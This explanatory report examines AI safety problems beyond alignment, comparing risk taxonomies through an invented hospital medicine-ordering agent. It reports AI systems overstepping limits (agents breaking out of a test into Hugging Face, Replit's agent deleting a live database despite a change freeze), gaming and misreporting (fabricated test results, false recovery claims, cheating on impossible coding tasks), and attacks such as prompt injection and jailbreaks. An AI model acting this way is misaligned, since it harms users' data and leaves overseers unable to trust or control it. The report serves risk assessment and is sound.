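# AI safety problems outside alignment, and how to build a complete safety assessment

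## What alignment means and what a safety assessment has to show

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Alignment is the part of that effort concerned with building systems that pursue what their makers intend. Many people use the two terms interchangeably, but a system can do exactly what its maker intended and still hurt someone, for example because a criminal is giving it orders or because it has a fact wrong. A safety assessment, the work of finding, measuring and judging all of a system's risks, has to cover those cases too.

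### The narrow sense of alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls a system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns only the system's motives. In Christiano's example, a system buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The system is still aligned, and better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

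*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It calls a system misaligned when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, whereas Christiano's definition refers to the operator. The difference matters once a company sells its model to customers who may want other things than it does. In what follows, alignment means that a system pursues what its developer intends, and misalignment means that it knowingly acts against that intent.

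An incident from 2026 fits the second description. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human oversight, broke out of an OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR classed this as a misalignment incident. The agents had recognised that nobody intended the attack but carried on. One wrote that the break-in was "outside intended scope".

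Few cases include a confession like that, and the words "knowingly" and "trying" in the definition are hard to pin down. Shah and colleagues stretch "knowingly" to cover an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training, and even a model whose training has taught it to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. Christiano admits that it is unclear what a motive is in a machine. He also admits that the objective a system was optimised for does not settle what it is trying to do, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction and it would still be wrong to describe people as trying to maximise it.

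Großmann adds that nobody can observe an intention directly, so after an accident almost any harm can be called "unintended" and the system misaligned. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of that year, it would have done what people wanted. If transformers later did society great damage, a judge who looked only at results would have to call the system misaligned. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. Before the test results come in, an assessor would therefore need the developer's statement of what the system should and should not do.

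### How wider definitions move the border

Other writers define alignment more broadly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes alignment with instructions from alignment with intentions, preferences, interests or values, and a system can satisfy one of these while failing another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also includes more parties, treating alignment as a relation among the user, the developer, the AI system and society. This relation fails when one of them gains at another's expense, such as when a user gains at society's expense by using the technology to dominate others. If a swindler has a model write scam letters, this is misuse under the narrow definition, and the model may still be fully aligned, but under the four-party definition it is a failure of alignment.

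*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends alignment further, to institutions. It calls for AI systems and the companies, markets and states around them to be aligned together with what people value. Its standard example is a recommendation engine that a company tunes to keep users on its platform. The engine does what the company wants, but some users end up scrolling compulsively, which they would not choose on reflection. This harm is a social problem if alignment is defined narrowly, since the engine is doing its job, but the full-stack definition counts it as misalignment. Most of the repair would then involve changing how the company earns money rather than changing the engine.

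Neither usage is a mistake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave the term open in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where alignment can refer to the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *Positive Alignment* (2026) includes a "negative" alignment whose core question is how to prevent an AI system from causing harm, including through dangerous use, a meaning broad enough to cover most of safety. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, lists six different problems that people call "the alignment problem", from avoiding a takeover by AI agents to securing good long-term outcomes for society. Grietzer objects that using a single name for all six tacitly assumes a theory about which of them matters most.

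So the claim that an aligned system is a safe system is nearly true by definition in the widest sense of "aligned" but false in the narrow sense. The narrow sense works better for an assessment because each kind of harm then gets its own tests and its own responsible people. Its drawback is that it takes the developer's intent as given, so a developer who sets out to build a tool for fraud and succeeds has built an aligned system.

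### Harm without misalignment

Four kinds of problem remain when a system is aligned in the narrow sense.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. The AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a sign of growing risk. A model without bad goals can still be misused. An attacker can pose as an engineer testing a company's own defences, and a model that tries to help such engineers, as its developer intended, will help the attacker too.

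Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that runs a power grid and does not know that one transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power outage. Neither the agent nor anyone else wanted this to happen. Shah and colleagues call such failures mistakes, and expect ordinary engineering practice, especially testing, to prevent most of them.

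Security means protecting a system, its weights and its data from theft and tampering. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. If a thief copies the weights of a well-behaved model and retrains the copy until it no longer refuses criminal requests, the copy can be used to harm people even though the developer's own model still behaves as intended.

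Systemic effects are harms that come from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together. For example, a hundred investment funds might each have a trading agent that sells when prices drop by a certain amount, as its owner wishes. A small drop triggers the first sales, which push the price down further, and the remaining agents sell in turn. Fixing one agent would not prevent the crash. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. The European Union's AI Act uses the similar term "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

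Real cases mix these problems. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, which combines misalignment, misuse and a security breach.

### One model in two places

The rest of this report uses an example whose facts and figures are all invented. A company has developed a general-purpose language model and sells access to it over the internet. A hospital group runs the model as an agent that orders medicines. Doctors write the prescriptions, the agent works out which medicine, strength and quantity each ward needs and prepares the order, and a pharmacist approves it.

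| | The model on the internet | The hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with an account, about three million people a week; companies that build products on it | Pharmacists and ward nurses in six hospitals |
| Tools | Web search; a closed-off space for writing and running programs | Prescriptions, stock lists, wholesalers' catalogues and emails, the ordering system |
| What it may do alone | Search, write, run programs in the closed-off space | Read the records, compare stock with need, draft about 2,000 orders a day |
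| What it may not do | Send messages or spend money | Send an order without a pharmacist's approval, change a prescription, alter its own permissions |
| Who could come to harm | Users who follow bad advice; targets of a fraud or cyberattack that a user prepares with it | Patients who get the wrong medicine or none; patients whose records leak; patients elsewhere, if excessive orders empty a wholesaler |

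Two systems therefore share one model. In standard usage, a model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is one or more models together with the interfaces, filters and tools around them. The company knows how it trained the model and the hospital group knows its wards, so they need each other's knowledge to assess the agent.

### Hazard, risk and what is left over

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that an assessor who checks only whether the agent does what its developer and the hospital want is confusing system requirements with safety requirements, which engineers have long kept separate. A system requirement states what the makers want, such as that a self-driving car shall get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement comes from asking who might get hurt in the process. In this example,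 the car shall not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can always meet the first requirement and still regularly break the second. Khlaaf accuses AI developers of treating system requirements as if they were safety requirements, and so excusing themselves from the work of safety.

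Khlaaf argues that even if a developer's intentions include "harm nobody", it still has to look for harm, because complex systems produce harms that the people who wrote the specification never thought of. That seems right. For example, someone could instruct the hospital agent to "order the correct medicine" without considering that two strengths of the same painkiller come in nearly identical boxes.

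Those boxes are a hazard, a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes both definitions from established safety engineering, which starts by describing the system and its surroundings and then looks for hazards. If the agent picks the wrong strength in one order out of 10,000, then at 2,000 orders a day it will make about 73 such errors a year. Some will be a nuisance, such as a weak headache tablet in place of a strong one, but a tenfold dose of morphine can kill.

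A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely, such as the pharmacist's approval, or less severe, such as an antidote in the ward cupboard. If pharmacists catch 95 of every 100 wrong orders, between three and four a year still reach a ward. The risk left after all safeguards are in place is called the residual risk, and it is almost never zero. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, which by its nature always carries some chance of a radioactive spill. The risk owner, safety engineers' term for the person with the authority to accept the residual risk, has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

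For this reason the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk rather than from all risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society (Singhal, 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy*). An assessor of the hospital agent has to show that three or four wrong orders a year, with their likely consequences, are a tolerable risk, and neither the company nor the agent may decide alone what is tolerable. The usual way to show this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

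### Safe in which setting

The words "in a stated setting" are important because safety depends on context. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI (2025)*, from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, records that the participants agreed on this even though they disagreed on how to define safety. A robot that spills water in a laboratory makes a mess, but the same spill in the home of a person who needs assistance may cause a bad fall.

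If, to save time, the hospital group lets the agent send orders without a pharmacist's approval, the model's weights and alignment stay the same. But all 73 wrong orders a year now go out, instead of three or four.

The change also increases the risk from deliberate attacks. The agent reads wholesalers' emails, and an outsider could hide an instruction in one of them, which is known as prompt injection. Before the change, the worst likely result was a strange draft on a pharmacist's screen, but now it is an actual delivery. The engineering principle of least privilege is meant for this kind of case. It says that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and it is the first of ten principles for managing agents that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues set out.

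Restoring the approval step would not necessarily restore the old figure. People who watch an automatic system get things right thousands of times tend to stop checking it closely, a tendency that Bengio, Clare and colleagues list as automation bias. The 95 in 100 applies to pharmacists on a particular ward with a particular workload, and somebody has to measure it there. The permission can also be partial. For example, it might be acceptable to let the agent order vitamin tablets unsupervised.

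Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions under which a system is designed to behave properly. The hospital agent's domain can be written down, from the list of medicines to the hours when a pharmacist is on duty. It is much harder to define a domain for the model on the internet, because three million people a week use it for their own purposes. Khlaaf argues that without a defined domain, such a model has too many risks to evaluate. Singhal makes a related argument about the large AI developers' safety frameworks, which mostly check whether a model stays within limits that the developer has set. Singhal accepts that such limits can lower the risk, but argues that they cannot by themselves show that the risk is tolerable once people use the model. Even if the company in the example has excellent test results for its model,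 the hospital group would still have to find out what happens on its own wards.

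## Would solving alignment make AI safe?

An assessor with a limited budget might postpone separate work on misuse, reliability, security and systemic effects, reasoning that misalignment is the gravest danger and that once researchers have solved it, the other problems will be minor or an aligned AI system will fix them. Most of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, define as hypothetical future AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They think the same tensions may exist in today's systems, with less at stake.

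### What "solved" means

Part of the disagreement is about what "solving alignment" means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects very capable AI to kill everyone unless something changes, and it defines success as survival: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". By the standard in the same text, an AGI would be acceptable if it could complete some enormous engineering task with a slightly less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Solving alignment to this standard would leave far more risk than any regulator of hospitals or nuclear plants would tolerate.

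The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* sets a much higher standard for alignment. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) It argues that AI should be aligned with values that a society has chosen democratically, so a system that helps a tyrant would count as misaligned. It also warns that teaching AI to follow its operator's intentions before this is possible may increase the danger.

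Under the narrow definition, a developer can get a similar result by broadening what it intends the model to do. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's constitution for how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic wants to avoid large-scale catastrophes, whether they come from mistakes by AI models, from people misusing them or from models with harmful values. So if Claude knowingly helps a poisoner, it is misaligned, and if it helps because it believes the poisoner's cover story, it has made a mistake. Whichever definition is used, someone still has to test whether Claude's refusals hold up.

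The remaining disagreements are about facts.

### Does obedience help the wrong people?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment and misuse pull against each other. In outline:

1. To cause a catastrophe with an AGI on purpose, a person has to be able to steer it.
2. Alignment techniques make AI systems easier to steer.
3. Some of the people who can use the techniques, or the systems that result, have bad aims.
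4. So alignment techniques increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

The philosopher Friederich argued that alignment makes misuse easier by definition, since a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because a system is always aligned with some group, and if that group includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is left outside it to harm. They instead examine whether several alignment techniques that researchers actually use make misuse easier.

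Representation engineering changes a model's answers by altering the numbers passing through its network. Researchers train a separate program to recognise which patterns in those numbers represent something like honesty or anger, then insert the pattern they want. This makes the model's answers more honest or less angry, but the same method can make them less honest. Großmann cites a related argument that the more sharply a model separates good from bad, the easier it is for an attacker to switch it from one to the other. For now, only designers can use representation engineering on a model whose weights are secret, but anyone can use it once the weights have been published or stolen.

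Companies usually use feedback to train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. In constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a would-be poisoner also needs a helpful, honest model, because a rambling, unreliable one gives poor instructions. Harmlessness training counters such misuse, but users keep finding prompts that get around it (jailbreaks), and a little further training can remove it. The inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

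Refusals would not stop all misuse even if jailbreaks disappeared. Großmann cites a game-theoretic result that if an AI system cannot tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest also helps the malicious. Großmann's own example is a small group of hackers who would normally give up when a target runs unfamiliar software. An aligned model explains the software, reads some logs and adapts some code for them. A legitimate engineer might need any of these answers, but together they make the break-in possible.

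The tension is clearest with corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or change its goals. Safety researchers want it because a corrigible system with the wrong goals can still be fixed. But anyone who takes control of such a system can also give it new goals. A very capable agent determined to resist misuse might succeed, and making it corrigible removes that protection.

Robustness research appears to carry much less risk of misuse. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are strange or hostile, which would make jailbreaks harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct route from it to a misuse catastrophe. It does carry an indirect risk, because a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect.

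I find the second premise the weakest.

An AI system can be easy for its developer to steer and hard for everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that a chatbot better aligned with its developer is more likely to refuse a user who asks how to build a bioweapon, provided the developer wants it to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and then to be less harmful. A tester of the version between those two steps posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, with names and reasons.

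Helpfulness training on its own increased the potential for misuse, and OpenAI's later training was meant to reduce it. No such training restrains the people who control the model. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a government could coerce the designers. In the invented example, if one in a million of the model's three million weekly users wanted help with a mass poisoning, the model would have to keep refusing three people, but a few engineers at the company could train the refusals away.

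Partly solving alignment can also be dangerous. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is aligned well enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not well enough for the release to benefit society. They still expect alignment work to do much more good than harm if funders guard against such effects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and examined only a few techniques.

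They also consider ways to avoid the tradeoff. One is to align AI with a much wider group than its owners. Another is to give it closed-ended goals, such as "have fun tonight" rather than "maximise pleasure", so that it has less use for unlimited power. A third is to build systems that follow learned habits instead of making plans. They acknowledge that these habits could still include seeking power. They have more confidence in social measures that can reduce both misuse and misalignment: slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, making developers liable for harm and checking who their customers are. The pharmacist's approval in the hospital example also addresses both problems, because it can stop a bad order whether it comes from a hijacked agent, a misaligned one or a simple error. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It helps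 independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

### Three limits on a solution

Großmann goes further and argues that alignment cannot be a complete solution, for three connected reasons.

The first concerns the target of alignment. People disagree about values and change their minds, and AI systems may help change them. If years of talking to AI agents make people more willing to let them act alone, the agents will have changed the standard people judge them by. The right target can also depend on facts nobody knows yet. For example, an AI system might help a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, and a new pathogen might later turn out to rely on nearly the same binding. Some philosophers answer that AI should follow principles chosen through a fair process, so nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann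 finds this more plausible but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

The second reason is that nobody can guarantee that a system will hit even a clearly stated target. Checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A finite number of tests also cannot certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Rare failures also add up. If the example model received 30 million requests a week and failed dangerously on one in a million, it would fail dangerously 30 times a week (the request count and failure rate are invented). Großmann concedes that the mathematical results describe worst cases and that narrow tasks may allow real guarantees. Ensuring that the hospital agent can order only from an approved list, for example, is quite feasible.

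Both reasons cast doubt on whether anyone will ever be able to declare alignment solved, but only Großmann's third reason bears on whether solving it would be enough. He argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are aligned individually can still do harm as a group. In one experiment he cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical principles less well, although the underlying models had all been trained on Claude's constitution. He admits that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. His logical point still holds, because one counterexample is enough to show that alignment does not compose, and the trading agents that set off a crash while each obeys its owner are such a counterexample.

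### Aligned systems with rival owners

The harm can also be deliberate. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines many owners, each with an AGI that faithfully follows orders:

1. Developers who solve alignment will probably use it to build AGI that obeys people.
2. If AI improves fairly gradually, stopping everyone else from building AGI will be risky or bloody.
3. If nobody does so, AGI will spread to many owners and will soon be able to improve itself.
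4. Whoever attacks first will then probably win.

The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In that game, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. War could break out even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

Much depends on the fourth step. If the victim of a first strike could still hit back, as a country with nuclear submarines can, attacking first would gain little. Nobody knows how much AGI would favour the attacker. The post acknowledges good arguments that the scenario is not inevitable.

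If one owner of AI pulls far ahead of the others, the danger is concentration of power. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check, and the better the machines were aligned with the dictator, the more complete the removal would be. Ordinary people might also lose their economic leverage if nobody needed their work. Competition between developers can also undermine a technical solution to alignment that already exists. If one developer spends six months applying it properly and a rival skips it, the rival gets to market first.

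### The case for putting misalignment first

MIRI's argument is about priority, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People will probably soon build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. With present methods, such AI will almost certainly be misaligned and kill everyone.
3. Nobody will get a second try.
4. The other problems matter only if people survive.
5. So preventing this outcome comes before everything else.

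The third premise explains much of MIRI's pessimism. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again. Experiments on weaker systems are of limited help because some problems, such as deliberate deception, may not appear until a system is capable enough to be dangerous. MIRI's *The Problem* reports that the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' summary.

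Lawfare's review of the book says the argument rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Opinions differ sharply on the first question. The forum post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models get better at following their developers' intent as they become more capable. It cites a test in which an AI trading agent had the chance to trade on inside information. The misbehaviour fell almost to zero when the agent's instructions strongly discouraged it. Commenters disputed the post's conclusion. One said a model had invented quotations when asked to quote from a scanned document. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when the instructions told it to report the problem instead. The Hugging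 Face break-in is even harder to reconcile with the post's argument.

Someone can accept MIRI's first four premises without accepting the fifth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that fast AI progress will bring many challenges besides misalignment, including new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. A critic objected that an AI takeover matters more than all of these. Moorhouse answered that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin every other preparation, but no couple spends their whole budget on car safety. The critic replied that a better comparison was a wedding where the bride or groom is about to join a mission to Mars, and half the engineers on the guest list think the mission is extremely likely to be fatal.

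Moorhouse also compared two people, one who puts the chance of a takeover at 60% and another who puts it at 1%. Work on preventing a takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Work on other problems matters only if there is no takeover, which the first person considers 40% likely and the second 99% likely. That work is therefore still about 0.4 times as valuable to the first person as to the second (40/99). The calculation assumes that both kinds of work are equally tractable and equally neglected. If the first person instead shared the critic's estimate of about a 90% chance of takeover, the figure would drop to 0.1. The critic also believes that the only real remedy is not to build such AI at all.

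MIRI's argument also assumes that rivals would soon catch up with the first developer of an aligned AGI. MIRI therefore holds that the aligned AGI must be put to a "pivotal use" that stops everyone else from building a misaligned one. Its deliberately extreme example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. On this view, alignment alone would not save anyone, because someone would still have to use the aligned system to solve a problem of coordination and security.

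Misalignment is not necessarily the top priority either. Criminals already misuse AI systems. If one of them used AI to start a pandemic, or if obedient AI systems kept a dictatorship in power, the harm might be as hard to undo as an AI takeover. Work on these other problems can also reduce the risk of misalignment. Better security keeps powerful models away from careless developers, and less competition between developers gives careful ones more time to test their models.

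### Could an aligned AI solve the rest?

A more hopeful argument for concentrating on alignment is that an aligned AI far more capable than people could work out how to prevent pandemics, secure computer systems and share wealth fairly. This would justify postponing the other work only if the AI can solve these problems, the problems can wait for it, and the people in charge of it ask for solutions and then adopt them.

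An aligned superintelligence could plausibly solve many technical problems, but often a problem can't wait for one. Forethought argues that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence, and that some solutions are feasible only beforehand. Its example is an agreement to share power after AGI. Countries and companies may sign one while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to sign. Smaller problems can also be too urgent to wait, such as a hospital patient getting the wrong medicine next week.

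The third condition depends on what people want. Companies mostly train AI to do the tasks customers give it, and even if it does them perfectly, customers may never ask it to make society fairer. People can also fail to act on a good answer. Many moral philosophers condemn factory farming, for example, but it continues.

Human researchers may also struggle to solve the problems that would outlast alignment in time. Some are partly philosophical, such as what people owe to AI systems that might be conscious, and philosophers have argued over comparable questions for centuries. There are several such problems, and failing at one could be enough to spoil the future. If very capable AI arrives within a decade, publishing research agendas and funding people to follow them is unlikely to solve every problem in time. Some who make this argument would pause AI development. Others would build AI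 of roughly human ability, stop there and use it to help with the research. But a pause would require rivals to agree, and AI may become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, which would leave little time to use it on the philosophical problems before much more capable AI arrives.

This pessimism applies much less to an assessor's everyday work. A hospital group can count wrong orders, and a company can measure how often testers get past its refusals. If either finds too many failures, it can add a check or withdraw a permission without first resolving a philosophical question.

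## Listing the ways a system can cause harm

A safety assessment starts with a list of hazards, because people won't test for or guard against a hazard nobody has thought of. A hospital group, for example, can't count wrong orders until somebody thinks to count them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but describe no systematic method. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk.

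Several groups have published general classifications of AI risk that an assessor can start from. They differ considerably, mainly because each sorts harms by a different criterion.

### Four ways to sort the same harms

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The user does in misuse, the AI system does in misalignment, and nobody does in mistakes and structural risks. A mistake follows directly from a short run of outputs, whereas a structural risk builds up over a long period. The researchers chose this grouping because harms in the same group tend to need the same defences. For example, checking customers' identities helps against criminals but not against a mistake involving a power line that needs maintenance.

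Whether a harm counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends on whether the reason for it lies outside or inside the system. An assistant that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. Shah and colleagues count it as misalignment when a loan-screening model rejects people because part of its network responds to their ethnicity.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) group risks roughly by how the harm comes about. Their international report has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2026 edition deliberately covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition included, so a hospital that copied its headings would have no entry for leaked patient records.

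Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, sort by what the harm damages. Their five areas are:

- misuse and criminal risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks;
- information integrity risks, where false or misleading content distorts public debate;
- critical system risks, where errors or attacks disrupt infrastructure, public services or important decisions;
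- social cognition and structural risks, which build up slowly in work, education and people's judgement;
- catastrophic and existential risks, such as losing control of highly autonomous systems.

The longest list is MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them by type of hazard or harm into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. It also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after the system's release.

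| | Sorts by | Security | Reliability | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Who has bad intent | No area of its own; a safeguard against misuse | Mistakes | Misalignment |
| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm comes about | No chapter of its own among the risks | Malfunctions, under "reliability challenges" | Malfunctions, under "loss of control" |
| Qiao and colleagues | What the harm damages | Critical system risks if an attack disrupts a service; otherwise mostly misuse and criminal risks | Critical system risks, or information integrity risks if the error is false content | Mostly catastrophic and existential risks |
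| Slattery and colleagues | Type of hazard or harm | Subdomain 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks | Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | Subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals |

Only the MIT list has a separate entry for security. Shah and colleagues treat security as a safeguard against misuse, which makes sense when the danger is a stolen model. But an assessor who worked only from their four areas could easily overlook an outsider who alters a wholesaler's catalogue so that the hospital agent orders the wrong drug. This outsider is not a user and gives the agent no instructions.

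### One deleted database, four labels

One case shows how much the choice of question matters. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live company database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. A freeze on all changes was in force, and Tom's Hardware quotes the instruction to the agent: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data from an earlier state would not work, but he recovered it manually. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

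This was not misuse under the DeepMind question, since nobody asked for the deletion. Whether it was misalignment or a mistake depends on what the agent "knew". It had been told not to change anything, which points to misalignment. But if it took the live database for a test copy because nothing in its surroundings marked the difference, it made a mistake. The agent said it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. That explanation is weak evidence, because the agent had just been wrong about the recovery, and Lemkin could not tell whether it had invented that answer or was unaware of the options. Asking about intent makes an assessor find out what information the agent had, but it draws attention away from the fact that the agent could reach live data.

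Under Bengio and colleagues' classification, the deletion is a malfunction whether the agent was confused or disobedient. That label is easy to agree on, but the two cases need different fixes.

Qiao and colleagues cite the deletion as an example of AI risk entering business operations, but they don't assign it to one of their five areas. The closest is critical system risks, although a list of business contacts isn't really critical infrastructure. Sorting by damage leads an assessor to ask who depended on the data and how far the disruption spread. It gives little information about the cause, because the case could go under the same heading if a hacker had deleted the same records through the agent.

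In the AI Incident Database, a program assigned the case to subdomain 7.3 of the MIT scheme, lack of capability or robustness. A person might as reasonably have chosen 7.1, because the agent acted against its user's orders, or 3.1, false or misleading information, because of what it told Lemkin afterwards. Someone who searched the database only for misalignment would miss the case. MIT researchers have begun to compare machine labels with the consensus of human reviewers, but the pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only 10 incidents, too few to estimate how often such labels are wrong.

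Replit's repairs did not depend on any of these labels. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. That separation would have protected the live records whether the agent was confused or disobedient, yet no heading in the four schemes would have directed an assessor to check for it directly.

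### Why the categories overlap and leave gaps

Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Each area is a set of defences, and a single event can call for two sets. If the developers of a coding agent cannot tell whether it misunderstood an instruction or ignored it, they should prepare for both.

The definitions leave gaps. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes all involve harm that the developer did not intend, so none of them covers a developer who intends harm. Slow failures of a single system are also hard to classify. Suppose the hospital agent orders slightly too little every week for a year because the wards record their stock late. This is too drawn out to be a mistake as Shah and colleagues define it, and it is not a structural risk, since changing one system would fix it.

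They also leave mistakes and structural risks out of their safety plan. The plan covers harm severe enough to damage humanity, which they consider much less likely to come from a mistake than from misuse or misalignment. That limit is sensible for their purpose, but a hospital can't adopt it, because a fatal dose of morphine is far below that level of severity.

Other classifications have similar problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It treats accidents only as something that makes the other three worse, so an assessor who used the three headings as a checklist might miss ordinary errors. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out an overlap in the MIT list, where an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons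 and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Slattery and colleagues handled such cases by putting each risk under the most relevant subdomain.

One way out is to describe a hazard by several properties and give up on finding the right box. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm;
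- competency: whether the system succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted;
- entity: whether a human, an AI system or both together cause it;
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several;
- linearity: whether the harm follows a simple chain of events or comes from feedback and cascades;
- reach: whether it stays with the people involved or spreads to others;
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

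The database deletion was an unintended failure by one agent. It involved a short chain of events, and the damage also reached people who had never used the agent. An assessor can record this without deciding what the agent knew. Filling in seven properties takes longer than choosing one label. Chin developed the properties for catastrophic risks, but none of them is specific to catastrophes.

Gaps in a list of hazards are more serious than overlaps, since a hazard that appears twice wastes only a few minutes. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, so an assessor who picks one at random will probably start with most subdomains missing. The broadest covers 20, and only 7% of the frameworks include risks from interactions between AI agents.

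### From a general list to a hazard log

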